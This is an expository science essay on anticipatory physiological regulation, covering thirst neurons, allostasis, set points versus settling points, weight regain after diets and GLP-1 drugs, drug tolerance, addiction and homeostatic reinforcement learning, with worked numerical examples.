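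Unlike the hunger neurons, the thirst neurons did not respond to the sight of water, or to hundreds of licks at an empty bottle. They responded to liquid in the mouth. Salty water, which makes dehydration worse, at first reduced their activity just as fresh water did. After about a minute the activity rose again, possibly because a sensor in the gullet or stomach had detected the salt. Even a piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth reduced the activity.

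These results closely match the numerical example. A cold, wet mouth usually means that water will soon reach the blood, so it is a good predictor. When the prediction is wrong, a slower signal corrects it. The thirst neurons combine both signals, so calling them only predictive or only error-correcting would be misleading.

Eating has the opposite effect. When fasted mice received food but no water, their thirst neurons became more active as soon as they started to eat, before the food had made their blood more concentrated. Silencing the neurons greatly reduced how much the mice drank with a meal but not how much they ate. Anticipation also affects the kidneys. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes two brain circuits that adjust the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, during eating and drinking, before the blood has detectably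 changed.

### Drinking by the clock

The thirst neurons in these experiments respond to a meal or drink that has already begun. *Clock-driven vasopressin neurotransmission mediates anticipatory thirst prior to sleep* (Gizowski et al., 2016) describes a case with no such trigger. Mice drink more in the last couple of hours before their main sleep period, although they don't need water then. When the researchers prevented this extra drinking, the mice were significantly dehydrated near the end of their sleep.

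The signal comes from the brain's central clock, whose neurons release vasopressin onto thirst neurons. When the researchers used light to trigger this release two hours early, the mice started drinking early. Blocking the release at the usual time prevented the extra drinking. This is very good evidence of feedforward, because the experiments both triggered and blocked the signal, and measured the error that the drinking normally prevents.

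The mouse's brain connects a clock to thirst, which is useful because mice lose water while they sleep. The mouse doesn't need to imagine waking up thirsty for this to work. Deans (2021), in *Biological Prescience*, gives a simpler example. When the gut bacterium *E. coli* enters an animal's mouth, it gets warmer and later runs out of oxygen. In the laboratory, warming alone makes it turn down genes for living with oxygen and turn up genes for living without it, while oxygen is still plentiful.

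Sterling holds that predictive regulation requires a brain. That may be true of a system that coordinates many organs and learns from experience, but *E. coli* predicts without one. Deans adds that preparing is most useful when the response takes a long time, and risky when the signal is unreliable. For example, a bacterium that switched genes in response to a warm day in the soil would have made the wrong preparations.

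### Allostatic load

A false forecast can make a system waste effort even if the variable looks stable. In the numerical example, the variable that settled at 104 stays there, but as long as the forecast lasts, the system adds 2 units every hour for a loss that never comes and then removes 2 units to correct the excess.

Bruce McEwen and Eliot Stellar introduced the term *allostatic load* in 1993 for the wear on the body's response systems when they have to hold a variable away from its previous level for a long time. For example, blood pressure has to rise when a person gets out of bed, or they may faint. But if it rises too often or stays high, it promotes the fatty plaques that block arteries. Stress hormones such as cortisol and adrenaline can similarly protect the body for an hour but damage it over several years.

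Researchers estimate a person's allostatic load by combining measurements such as stress hormones, blood pressure, abdominal fat and markers of inflammation. Adar, Shakargy and Ilan (2025), in *The Constrained Disorder Principle*, cite a meta-analysis of 17 studies in which a high load went with a 22% higher risk of death from any cause and a 31% higher risk from cardiovascular disease. This doesn't show that preparation caused the harm, because high blood pressure and abdominal fat are bad for people whether or not a prediction produced them.

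A later version of the idea defines load as the total energy an animal needs to stay alive, carry out its routine activities and cope with unpredictable disturbances. If the load exceeds the energy available, the animal goes into an emergency state and may abandon breeding or migration. If the load stays high while food is plentiful, the animal may instead develop high blood pressure or insulin resistance. Because this definition includes the energy needed to cope with unpredictable disturbances, load measures the total demand on the body rather than the energy used for anticipation.

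McEwen also defined "allostasis" differently, as the process by which the body adapts to stressors to maintain homeostasis. By homeostasis he meant the stability of the few variables on which life immediately depends, such as the blood's oxygen and acidity. Allostasis serves homeostasis on this definition, so the two can't be rivals, whereas Sterling wanted allostasis to replace homeostasis. He and Eyer also meant the term to describe efficient regulation, but Ramsay and Woods observe that many later writers use it for regulation that places a heavy burden on the body and leads to disease.

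### Is allostasis a new theory?

Ramsay and Woods report that Carpenter, writing in 2004, considered allostasis a vague cluster of ideas that had always belonged to homeostasis. He blamed teachers for presenting negative feedback "as if it were the only kind of biological control system". Students who believed this would naturally think that anticipation refuted homeostasis.

In *Defining stress as a prelude to mapping its neurocircuitry: no help from allostasis*, Day (2005) thought that a poorly developed conceptual framework was already limiting the questions researchers asked about stress and the brain. He also asked whether homeostasis already includes the cost of regulation, in which case the term "homeostatic load" would do just as well as "allostatic load".

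The history strongly supports the critics. Hammel and his colleagues had built adjustable set points into their models of body temperature about 25 years before Sterling and Eyer's chapter. In 1986 Martin Moore-Ede proposed "predictive homeostasis" after noticing that daily cycles in body temperature and several hormones began before the changes in light or sleep that were thought to cause them. Ramsay and Woods list a dozen terms, including rheostasis, homeorhesis and heterostasis, that physiologists have coined for kinds of regulation Cannon's model seemed to leave out.

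The critics' case is weaker if they claim that Cannon's own theory included anticipation. He allowed for variation, and in 1929 he postulated that several factors cooperate, either at once or in succession. But he also postulated that a state stays steady because any tendency to change automatically meets greater resistance, which means the response comes after the change. Ramsay and Woods find no discussion of learning or anticipation in his accounts of homeostasis, though by 1945 he knew of Pavlov's finding that animals secrete digestive juices before they eat.

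Ramsay and Woods nevertheless think that the concept of homeostasis can include anticipation, because learning only makes a corrective response happen earlier. Berridge counts a response as homeostatic only if a disturbance of the regulated variable triggered it. So Ramsay and Woods would call a mouse's drinking before sleep homeostatic, but Berridge would not. They could agree on everything the mouse does and every neuron involved, so this part of the dispute is about what "homeostasis" means.

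Lee argues that anticipation changes more than the timing of regulation. On his view, the brain predicts what the environment will demand, and the body appears to defend a constant value only when the brain expects the environment to stay the same. He argues that physiologists saw constancy because little changed in their laboratories. This may be true in some cases, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. If a steady variable reflects a prediction of sameness and a changing one reflects a prediction of change, no record of the variable can count against the theory.

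### What experiments could settle

Sterling's claim that the brain coordinates regulation as a central commander is easier to test. In 1973, Carlisle and Ingram changed the temperatures of the spinal cord and the hypothalamus in opposite directions, and the animals' warming and cooling responses ran at the same time. A single controller should have produced only one of them. Evelyn Satinoff concluded in 1978 that each response has its own controller. She also accepted that a normal animal in a hot or cold place never shows this conflict, so separate controllers may usually produce results that look coordinated.

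This evidence counts against Cannon as much as against Sterling, since Cannon also thought that the body's responses worked together towards a useful end. Ramsay and Woods therefore recommend that researchers study the individual loops and how they interact, not just the value of the regulated variable. The two theories can predict the same value. For example, an integral controller and a correct forecast can both hold a variable at 100.

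The share of regulation that is predictive is also an empirical question. Adar and colleagues doubt that prediction plays much of a role. They think living systems cope by widening or narrowing the range of their random variation, with no high-level plan, and that predictable and unpredictable events do not need different treatment. The mice that drink before sleep are a problem for this view, because the drinking depends on the time of day and they become dehydrated without it. But Sterling's claim that regulation is mostly predictive needs far more evidence than a few examples from hunger and thirst. Researchers would have to remove the anticipatory response and measure the resulting error for many variables, as Gizowski and colleagues did for water.

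To test Sterling's account of high blood pressure, researchers would reduce the demands on patients for long enough that the brain's supposed prediction should change. If Sterling is right, the patients' kidneys should release salt, their vessels should relax and their appetite for salt should fall, all at about the same time and without drugs.

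## When the defended level itself moves

In Sterling's account of high blood pressure, a persistent prediction keeps returning the pressure to a value that is too high. A stable level can also move because something resets the set point, or because the flows in and out of a system balance at a new level without any set point. An observer who sees only the level can't tell which of the three has happened.

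### Fever and the sauna

A person with an infection and a person in a sauna can both have a temperature of 39°C. The person in the sauna sweats and wants to leave, while the person with the infection shivered as their temperature rose and wanted another blanket. Ramsay and Woods describe the physiologist C. J. Gordon's terms for this difference. In a *forced* change, the surroundings push the variable and the body resists. In a *regulated* change, the body's own responses move the variable, as if its set point had gone up.

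Warming and cooling both people shows which temperature each body is defending. Both will sweat if they get hotter. If somebody cools them to 38°C, the feverish person starts to shiver again, while the person from the sauna keeps sweating.

Fever is the textbook case of a moving set point, but even in fever nobody has found one. As Satinoff argued, each warming or cooling response seems to have its own controller. Ramsay and Woods conclude that each response starts at its own threshold, and that body temperature is a *balance point*, the value at which all the responses and the effects of the surroundings cancel out. An infection that shifted all the thresholds together would look the same as one that reset a central set point.

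### Why a constant push looks like a higher set point

The system in the earlier numerical example has a set point of 100, a loss of 2 units an hour and a gain of 0.5, and it settles at 96. Raising the set point to 104 would make it settle at 100. So would keeping the set point at 100 and adding a constant push of 2 units an hour, which could be a forecast of the loss.

They match because the hourly response is the same in both:

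0.5 × (100 − level) + 2 = 0.5 × (104 − level)

In general, a constant push has the same effect as raising the set point by

push / gain = 2 / 0.5 = 4

The equation holds at every level, not just at 100, so the two systems take the same path to 100, recover from a disturbance at the same speed and drop to the same level if the loss doubles. As long as the push stays constant, an experimenter couldn't tell the systems apart by recording the variable, however long they recorded it.

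Two other interventions do separate them. The first removes whatever triggers the push, such as a place or a time of day. The second weakens the correction but not the push, here by halving the gain to 0.25.

| | Set point raised to 104 | Set point of 100 and a push of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 2 | settles at 100 | settles at 100 |
| Loss doubles to 4 | settles at 96 | settles at 96 |
| Trigger for the push removed | settles at 100 | settles at 96 |
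| Correction halved, push unaffected | settles at 96 | settles at 100 |

Both tests can fail to distinguish the two systems. If the trigger controls the set point itself, removing it lowers the level in both systems. If a drug halves the push along with the correction, both systems settle at 96. The experimenter therefore needs to know which part of the loop each treatment affects.

Changing the load works only if the push is a forecast that learns. When the loss doubles, both systems first drop to 96. A learning forecast should then grow from 2 to 4 and bring the level back to 100, but the system with the raised set point stays at 96. (Integral control would also bring the level back.)

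In 1961 Kjell Johansen exposed armadillos to air at −5°C, and they shivered so hard that their bodies became up to 3°C warmer than in comfortable surroundings. Hammel and a colleague later found that the extra warmth lasted through a three-hour exposure. This puzzled Hammel, because a loop that responds to a cold core should stop producing extra heat once the core is warm.

He considered a raised set point as one explanation. Ramsay and Woods suggest instead that cold sensors near the skin constantly drive heat production, whatever the core temperature, and that the animal therefore produces more heat than it loses. Warming the skin wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because cold skin might also raise the set point. Looking for cooling responses would be more useful, because an animal has reason to cool itself if its skin sensors have driven it above its set point, but not if it is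 still warming towards a higher one.

### Levels with no set point

A lake can have a stable depth even though nothing regulates it. Rain flows in at a rate that doesn't depend on the depth, but water flows out faster when the lake is deeper. When rainfall increases, the lake rises until the outflow matches the inflow. *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) uses this analogy to explain a settling point.

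Suppose 2 units flow into a lake every hour and 2% of its contents flow out. It settles at 100, because 2% of 100 is 2. If somebody drains it to 80, only 1.6 units an hour flow out, so it slowly refills. Written as an equation, its hourly change looks just like error correction:

2 − 0.02 × level = 0.02 × (100 − level)

So the lake behaves like a proportional controller with a set point of 100 and a gain of 0.02. Because the gain is so low, the lake's level is easy to move. If the inflow drops by half a unit an hour, the lake settles at 75, whereas an equal increase in the earlier regulator's loss lowers its level by only 1.

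Speakman and Hall (2023), in *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*, describe a version of this idea from control theory, in which a set point and a passive balance are the two ends of a continuum of feedback gain. Changing the load shows where a system lies on that continuum. Watching the inflow also helps, because in a passive system such as a lake, a low level does not increase the inflow.

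### Body weight after a diet

Speakman and colleagues estimate that an average 45-year-old man in western Europe uses about 5,180 megajoules (MJ) of energy a year. If he gains half a kilogram in that time, he has eaten only about 0.27% more than he used, or roughly the energy of a cup of white coffee a day. Such a close match need not come from a precise regulator, because a lake also matches its outflow to its inflow almost perfectly over a year without one.

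The set-point model of body weight dates from 1953, when Gordon Kennedy proposed that fat releases a signal that the brain compares with a target. Leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, was discovered in 1994 and seemed to be that signal. People whose leptin gene doesn't work eat enormous amounts and become extremely obese. However, most obese people produce plenty of leptin, and daily injections of it reduce their weight much less than the model predicts.

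The model also does not easily explain why whole populations have become heavier since the 1980s, or why people gain weight when they marry or go to college. Its defenders can reply that the set point has gone up. The evolutionary model in *Fatness and fitness* gives this reply some theoretical support, because it implies that the level of reserves an animal defends should change with its food supply. But Speakman and colleagues object that a set point that changes with a person's marital status is no longer "set". The objection is fair unless the defenders can say in advance how far the set point will move and why.

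The settling-point model treats body fat like the water in a lake, which rises or falls until outflow matches inflow. Speakman and colleagues imagine a 70 kg person who eats and uses 12 MJ a day, then cuts intake to 9 MJ. The person loses weight, and a smaller body uses less energy, so the loss slows and stops once expenditure has also fallen to 9 MJ. If the person goes back to eating 12 MJ, weight rises until expenditure is 12 MJ again, which happens at the old weight.

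Both models predict that a dieter will return to the old weight, but they differ on how much the dieter eats along the way. If there is a set point, the dieter should eat more than before the diet until the lost fat is back. If there is only a settling point, the dieter should regain the weight while eating the same amount as before the diet.

The Minnesota Experiment, which Ancel Keys and his colleagues published in 1950, comes close to testing this. People of normal weight ate very little until they had lost about a quarter of their weight. Their weight levelled off, as the settling-point model predicts. But when the restriction ended, they regained weight faster than they would have by merely resuming their old habits. A later analysis found that their overeating afterwards depended partly on how much fat and, to a lesser extent, lean tissue they had lost, and just as much on their psychological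 and biological reactions to the restriction itself. Other studies have found that a dieter's resting energy use falls by more than the lost tissue can explain.

This is good evidence that people actively resist large losses of weight. It is less clear whether they resist gains or small losses. On the *dual-intervention-point* model, the body strongly resists a change in weight only when weight falls below a lower boundary or rises above an upper one. Between the two, weight drifts with food supply and habit. The lower boundary would protect against starvation. The upper one might once have protected against predators, and it may have drifted upwards in some people after early humans had weapons and fire and no longer needed to outrun predators.

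This model predicts that dieters who have gone below the lower boundary will be very hungry until they are back above it. Those who stop between the boundaries should feel no special pressure from the body to regain weight, but will probably regain it anyway if they go back to the surroundings that made them heavy. The participants in Minnesota may have crossed the lower boundary, while most people on ordinary diets may not have.

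The model fits a lot of evidence, partly because its boundaries can differ from person to person. To test it, researchers would have to underfeed and overfeed the same people by various amounts and look for a range in which neither appetite nor energy use responds.

A more general model by John de Castro and Sheila Plunkett has no set points for weight. Environmental influences push a person's intake up or down, and bodily influences both affect intake and respond to it. When de Castro doubled one environmental influence in a simulation, body weight fluctuated, then settled 7% higher and stayed there. After a loss, the simulated intake would restore the new weight. Here again, a constant push produces what looks from outside like a raised set point.

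### When people stop GLP-1 drugs

Semaglutide and tirzepatide mimic gut hormones, including one called GLP-1, and reduce appetite. In the numerical example, such a drug could be modelled as a constant downward push or as a lower set point, and weight would follow the same path either way. Stopping the drug shows whether the change outlasts it.

The lower weight mostly doesn't last after people stop taking the drug. Marchetti, Campisano and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, regard two randomised trials as the most reliable evidence. In STEP 4, everyone took semaglutide for 20 weeks. Those who then switched to a placebo gained 6.9% over the next 48 weeks, while those who stayed on the drug lost another 7.9%. In SURMOUNT-4, people who switched from tirzepatide to a placebo gained 14.0% over 52 weeks, while those who continued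 lost another 5.5%. Of those who switched, 16.6% kept off at least 80% of the weight they had lost, compared with 89.5% of those who continued.

The meta-analysis *Weight regain following discontinuation of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists in adults* pooled six studies with 8,993 patients and found an average weight gain of 9.11% after patients stopped taking the drugs. It rated the evidence as low-quality, partly because the studies differed so much.

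Budini, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, fitted a curve to six trials with 3,236 participants. If t is the number of weeks since a person stopped the drug, then

share of lost weight regained = 75.3% × (1 − e^(−0.0302t))

This gives about 60% after a year. The remaining distance to the plateau of 75.3% halves every 23 weeks.

The shape of this curve is not evidence that the body is returning to a set point, because the lake, which has no set point, refills along a curve of the same shape. Measurements of how much people ate after stopping treatment would be more informative, since people whose bodies were returning to a set point should eat more than they did before treatment for a while. Marchetti and colleagues note that lower leptin, more of the hunger hormone ghrelin and reduced energy use could all contribute to the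 regain, but that these studies generally did not test this.

If weight levels off with a quarter of the lost weight still off, a fixed set point cannot fully explain it. A settling point could move if people kept some new habits, and on the dual-intervention-point model weight could stop anywhere between the boundaries. However, the plateau is extrapolated beyond the 52 weeks of data. People in an extension of the STEP 1 trial were still 5.6% below their starting weight a year after stopping semaglutide, but that doesn't show where their weight would have levelled off.

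What people do may also change how much weight they regain. In one trial, a year after treatment ended, people who had combined the GLP-1 drug liraglutide with supervised exercise had kept off 5.1 kg more than people who had taken only the drug. Marchetti and colleagues judged this result to be at high risk of bias because so many participants had dropped out. Budini and colleagues mention another study in which people on a low-carbohydrate diet regained almost nothing. If such results hold up, they would be evidence that the defended level depends on continuing habits rather than on a value stored in the brain.

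### Tolerance that overshoots

Nitrous oxide lowers a rat's body temperature the first time the rat breathes it. With repeated exposure the effect fades, which is ordinary tolerance. Ramsay and his colleagues found that the effect can then reverse, so that the gas makes the rats warmer than normal.

Prediction can explain the fading. In *Physiological Regulation*, Ramsay and Woods (2016) describe how an animal learns to counteract a drug as soon as it notices the cues that usually come before the drug. Experimenters have tested this by separating the cue from the drug. A tolerant animal that receives the drug without the cue gets a much stronger effect, because nothing opposes it. If the cue appears without the drug, the animal's response pushes its body in the opposite direction to the drug's effect and produces something like withdrawal. Similarly, food that arrives without warning raises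 blood glucose too high, and a signal for food that never comes can make it fall too low.

A good prediction should let the body cancel a drug's effect without overcorrecting while the drug is still acting. Yet the body can overcorrect for fentanyl, a painkiller, as well as for nitrous oxide. In one experiment, 14 rats received fentanyl continuously from a pump under the skin. At first they were less sensitive to pain than rats that received salt water, but later they became more sensitive. Withdrawal can't explain this change because the pump was still supplying the drug.

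In the numerical example, the drug could remove 2 units an hour and the learned response add 3. The system then settles at 102, where its feedback removes the extra 1 unit an hour. A learned response that adjusted to its forecasting errors would shrink from 3 to 2, so the overshoot shouldn't last. If it does, one possible explanation is that several controllers each learn to offset the drug and together overcompensate.

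Ramsay and Woods propose that the rats' heat production overwhelms cooling responses that are still active, like a furnace and an air conditioner running in the same flat. That would be evidence against a raised set point, because raising the set point should turn the cooling off. They would reserve "allostasis" for disordered regulation of this kind, not for the efficient regulation that Sterling had in mind.

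Sometimes the response also outlasts its cause. When researchers repeatedly gave rats a drug that makes the kidneys lose sodium, the rats drank salty water to replace it. Many kept taking in too much salt for the rest of their lives, long after the losses had stopped. Neither a constant load nor a forecast that keeps learning would produce this.

### Addiction as a moved level of reward

In 1998 Serge Ahmed and George Koob let rats press a lever for cocaine. Rats with access for one hour a day took a low and steady amount, while those with six hours took more and more over time. Ahmed and Koob suggested that the rats' "hedonic set point" had gone up, so that they needed more cocaine to reach the level they were defending. A homeostatic reinforcement-learning model has since reproduced the escalation.

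Koob and Michel Le Moal developed this into an allostatic theory of addiction in 2001. The regulated variable is roughly how good or bad the animal feels. They call it "reward", but it isn't a signal that a learning agent is trained to accumulate. A drug raises this variable, and opposing "anti-reward" processes in the brain lower it again. With repeated use, those processes become too strong and don't switch off properly, so the animal feels worse than it did before it first took the drug. Taking more relieves this for a while but also strengthens the opposing processes, so the level sinks further.

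The 1998 suggestion raises the set point, whereas the later theory adds a downward push. In the numerical example, raising the set point from 100 to 104 makes the response jump from 2 units an hour to 4, but the response falls back to 2 as the level climbs from 96 to 100. If the set point stays at 100 and a push takes away another 2 units an hour, the level falls to 92 and the response rises to 4 for as long as the push lasts. If drug-taking is the response, the push explains a lasting increase in intake more easily. A raised set point could also explain it if the drug's effect wears off faster at higher levels, but the rat would then end up feeling better than before rather than worse.

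In *Neuroplasticity of the extended amygdala in opioid withdrawal and prolonged opioid abstinence*, Kaplan and Thompson (2023) apply the theory to opioids such as heroin and morphine. They distinguish craving for the drug's pleasure, which makes it hard to stop once one has started, from craving for relief, which makes it hard not to start again. There is little doubt that withdrawal is unpleasant. Rats with morphine implants avoid a compartment where researchers gave them a drug that triggers withdrawal.

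It is less clear that this unpleasantness drives drug-taking. In another procedure Kaplan and Thompson describe, animals press a lever for an opioid in the presence of a cue they associate with withdrawal. The cue makes them press less. If they took the drug mainly for relief, one would expect a reminder of withdrawal to make them press more. A defender of the relief explanation could answer that a frightening cue disrupts whatever an animal is doing. That is true, but it means the procedure can't count as evidence for relief craving either.

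Escalating intake is also weak evidence about how a rat feels. Berridge's work showed that wanting and liking can change independently, so the rats with six hours of access might have come to want cocaine more without feeling any worse between sessions. They had also taken more cocaine in total and had more practice at getting it. A better test would measure their capacity for reward without using cocaine, for example by finding the weakest brain stimulation they will work for. If the theory is right, that threshold should rise before their intake does.

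Ramsay and Woods accept the theory's claim that opposing processes can overcorrect, but they see no need for a stored level of reward that the brain uses as a reference. On their view, the rat's mood settles where the drug-taking and the anti-reward processes balance, so researchers should measure the strength of each. Those measurements would also help with a gap in the theory, because saying that "anti-reward" processes fail to switch off describes the problem without explaining it. Former opioid users can remain unusually sensitive to pain after at least five months without the drug, so something in the body does persist. But sensitivity to pain is not the same as low mood, and neither explains why many people who take opioids never become addicted.

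## How a set point becomes a reward to maximise

Hull held that reward is the reduction of a drive, but he had no mathematics for an animal with several needs, and he couldn't easily explain why animals eat before they run short of energy. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin tried to solve both problems with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. A programmer usually decides what counts as reward, but in *homeostatic reinforcement learning* the agent calculates its reward from the state of its own body.

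### The drive function

In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, started with a list H of internal variables, such as blood glucose and temperature. Each variable h_i has a set point h*_i. The drive is a single number for how far the whole list is from its set points:

d(H) = (Σ |h*_i − h_i|^m)^(1/n)

To calculate it, one raises the size of each error to the power m, adds up the results and takes the nth root. (Some of the papers swap the two letters.) The reward for an outcome, such as a mouthful of food, is the resulting drop in drive:

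reward = drive before − drive after

If the drive goes up, the reward is negative and acts as a punishment.

Suppose m = 4 and n = 2. The drive of an animal with a single need is then the square of the error, so a deficit of 20 gives a drive of 400. Each portion of food adds 10 units.

| Outcome | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portion at a deficit of 20 | 400 | 100 | +300 |
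| A second portion, at a deficit of 10 | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| A third portion, at the set point | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| One portion at a deficit of 30 | 900 | 400 | +500 |
| One portion at a deficit of 20, with an unrelated deficit of 20 | 565.7 | 412.3 | +153.4 |

The fall in reward from 300 to 100 shows diminishing value, and the further fall to −100 shows satiation. The agent needs no separate rule to stop eating, because more food at the set point is a punishment. The reward of 500 shows the effect of deprivation, since the same portion is worth more to a hungrier animal. The last row shows competition between needs, since food is worth about half as much to an animal that is also short of water.

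With the same numbers, the agent is risk-averse. A sure portion of 10 gives a reward of 300. An even chance of nothing or a portion of 20 gives a reward of 0 or 400, which averages 200. The agent therefore prefers the sure portion, although both options offer the same amount of food on average.

If m = n, the drive for a single need equals the size of the error. Every portion below the set point then earns a reward of 10, however hungry the animal is, and the agent is indifferent to the gamble. If m = 2 and n = 1, the diminishing value remains but the competition between needs disappears. With two deficits of 20, one portion reduces the drive from 800 to 500, which gives the same reward of 300 as when food is the only need. The drive has all the properties only if m > n > 1.

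Animals show these properties. When experimenters raise the number of lever presses each reward requires until a rat gives up, rats keep pressing for longer if they are hungrier or the reward is bigger. Thirst makes animals work less for food. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to reproduce behaviour they already knew about, so the agreement is weak evidence. The formula is still of some interest because it is short and can produce all of this behaviour.

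A riskier prediction is that a portion larger than the deficit is less rewarding than one that matches it. At a deficit of 20, a portion of 20 gives a reward of 400, one of 30 gives 300, and one of 40 gives nothing, because it leaves the animal as far above its set point as it was below. Older models multiply the size of the outcome by the animal's deprivation, so they predict that a bigger portion is always more rewarding.

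### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

Reinforcement learning agents usually discount future rewards. They multiply a reward by a number γ, between 0 and 1, for each step they have to wait. If γ is 0.9 and a step is an hour, a reward of 100 is worth 90 now if it arrives in an hour and 81 if it arrives in two.

Call the starting drive D_0, the drive after one step D_1, and so on up to D_w. The total discounted reward is

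(D_0 − D_1) + γ(D_1 − D_2) + γ²(D_2 − D_3) + … + γ^(w−1)(D_(w−1) − D_w)

Each drive between the first and the last appears twice. For example, D_1 appears once as −D_1 and once as +γD_1, which together make −(1 − γ)D_1. Collecting the terms in this way gives

total reward = D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + … + γ^(w−2)D_(w−1)) − γ^(w−1)D_w

The agent can't change its starting drive, D_0. If it finishes at the set point, D_w is zero and the final term vanishes. That leaves the negative discounted sum of the drives along the way, so the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises the discounted deviation from the set point. This is the central result of *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014).

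Three ways of getting from a deficit of 20 to the set point show how it works.

| Behaviour | Drive, hour by hour | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total reward without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a portion in each of the first two hours | 400, 100, 0, 0 | 390 | 400 |
| Waits an hour, then does the same | 400, 400, 100, 0 | 351 | 400 |
| Sinks to a deficit of 30, then eats a double portion and a single one | 400, 900, 100, 0 | 301 | 400 |

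With discounting, the agent prefers to eat at once. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the middle term of the formula disappears, so only the first and last drives count. Starving for an hour lowers the agent's total reward by 500, but eating restores all of it.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay stable, and offer this as an explanation of why animals are impatient. But their argument shows only that an agent needs discounting if its reward is a *drop* in drive, so stability alone doesn't explain impatience. An agent could instead receive a penalty each hour equal to its current drive. The three behaviours would then bring penalties of 100, 500 and 1,000 after the first hour begins, and the agent would prefer the first without any discounting.

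The two kinds of reward are closely related:

D_t − D_(t+1) = −(1 − γ)D_(t+1) + (D_t − γD_(t+1))

The first part is a penalty proportional to the drive. The second is a bonus for progress, and its discounted total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. Programmers call such bonuses *reward shaping* and use them to help an agent learn faster without changing which behaviour is best. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note the connection to reward shaping in their review of the theory, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*.

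The equivalence can fail if the agent runs out of time before it reaches the set point, because the final drive then counts ten times as heavily, when γ is 0.9, as it would partway through. Keramati and Gutkin say the result holds for any form of discounting, but the proof uses a constant γ. If γ changes with the delay, the agent minimises a sum of deviations with different weights, which can favour different behaviour.

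The result is also about the best possible behaviour, which a learner may never find. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent with no prior knowledge started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time, at first at random. Each step outwards brought a punishment, so the agent became less likely to repeat that step. Over a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin report that agents stayed within bounds even without discounting, which again suggests that discounting is less essential than they claim. But small steps made the task easy, because the agent could learn from a series of slightly worse positions, which an animal can't do if its next step takes it off a cliff.

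Not every regulator maximises this reward. The proportional controller in the earlier example settles at 96 when its set point is 100. An agent that could add any amount without penalty would get more reward by going to 100 and staying there. Maximising reward is equivalent to regulating *as well as possible*, and only when the reward comes from a drive. A reward of one unit for every pound in a bank account, for example, has no set point.

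### Learning to shiver before the cold

The review by Yoshida and colleagues describes a simulated animal that hears a bell before its surroundings turn cold. At each moment it can shiver or not. At first it does nothing useful when the bell rings, and its temperature falls below the set point on every trial. With practice it starts to shiver at the bell, so it is slightly too warm when the cold arrives and slightly too cool afterwards. It doesn't learn to shiver when there is no bell and no cold.

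A calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that an hour after the bell, the cold lowers the animal's temperature by 2 degrees, the temperature then returns to normal by itself, and the drive is again the square of the error. If the animal does nothing, its drive is 0 before the cold and 4 during it. If it warms itself by 1 degree at the bell, its drive is 1 both times. With a γ of 0.9, the discounted deviation is 3.6 if it does nothing and 1.9 if it warms itself by 1 degree. Warming by 2 degrees gives 4, which is worse than doing nothing.

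Keramati and Gutkin proved that the best amount of warming is half the expected drop when the discount factor, γ, is just below 1. An agent that discounts future rewards more heavily prepares less, because the discomfort of being too warm comes first. When γ is 0.5, the best warming in this example is a third of the drop. With no discounting, every amount of warming gives a total reward of zero, so the agent has no reason to prepare.

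Whether the agent prepares also depends on the shape of the drive. If m = n, the drive equals the size of the error, and doing nothing is best. The agent prepares only because one error of 2 degrees is worse than two errors of 1 degree.

Keramati and Gutkin compared a similar simulation with an example of the learned drug tolerance described earlier. In 1980 Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a cue before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days, and when the cue was then given without ethanol, the rats became warmer than normal. In the simulation, the cue appeared an hour before the ethanol, and the agents could choose either a warming response or no response. They learned to choose the warming response, and they too would overheat if the ethanol never came.

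### Whether allostasis needs a moving set point

In these simulations the set point never changes, and the program contains no separate forecast of the temperature. The agent learns which action at the bell leads to the smallest deviations over the next few hours. But somebody who recorded only its temperature would see it rise at the bell, and could easily conclude that the bell had raised its set point.

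So Sterling could be right that the body prepares for needs in advance, even if its set points are fixed. A regulator can anticipate needs by moving its set point, or by keeping the set point fixed and learning to minimise future deviations from it.

Yoshida and colleagues consider fever in an imagined agent that regulates both its temperature and its immune signals. An infection disturbs the immune signals, and a higher temperature helps to restore them. The agent may therefore heat itself above its temperature set point for a while to reduce its total error in the long run. If somebody cooled it from 39°C to 38°C, it would shiver as a feverish person does, even though its set point was still 37°C.

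Tasty food can produce a similar illusion. Keramati and Gutkin gave some foods a fixed bonus on top of the drop in drive. With squared errors and portions of 10, an agent eats another portion of ordinary food whenever its deficit is more than 5, because the portion brings it closer to the set point. If each portion also earns a bonus of 100, it eats whenever it has any deficit at all. An agent with no bonus and a set point 5 units higher would do exactly the same. In general,

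apparent rise in set point = bonus / (2 × portion size)

This is much like the constant push in the previous section, except that the push now comes through the value of the food.

Real set points may still move, but anticipation, fever and overeating aren't enough to prove it. Keramati and Gutkin also seem mistaken when they say that allostasis allows only reflexes, whereas in their theory an animal can learn to take any useful action in advance, such as pressing a lever for warmth when it sees a signal for cold. In Sterling's account of allostasis, animals walk to a warmer place before they cool.

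### Taste as an estimate of the reward

Food takes a long time to digest, so an agent that waited for its drive to fall would have trouble learning which action had helped. In the model, the agent estimates from taste and smell how the food will change its internal state, and immediately calculates the reward from that estimate. The internal state changes only when the nutrients arrive.

The model explains an experiment by David McFarland in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. He then switched off the green key and offered a yellow one. Animals soon learned to use the yellow key if it delivered water to the mouth, but not if it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. In the model, water the animal doesn't taste has an estimated value of zero, so it earns no reward even though it reduces thirst.

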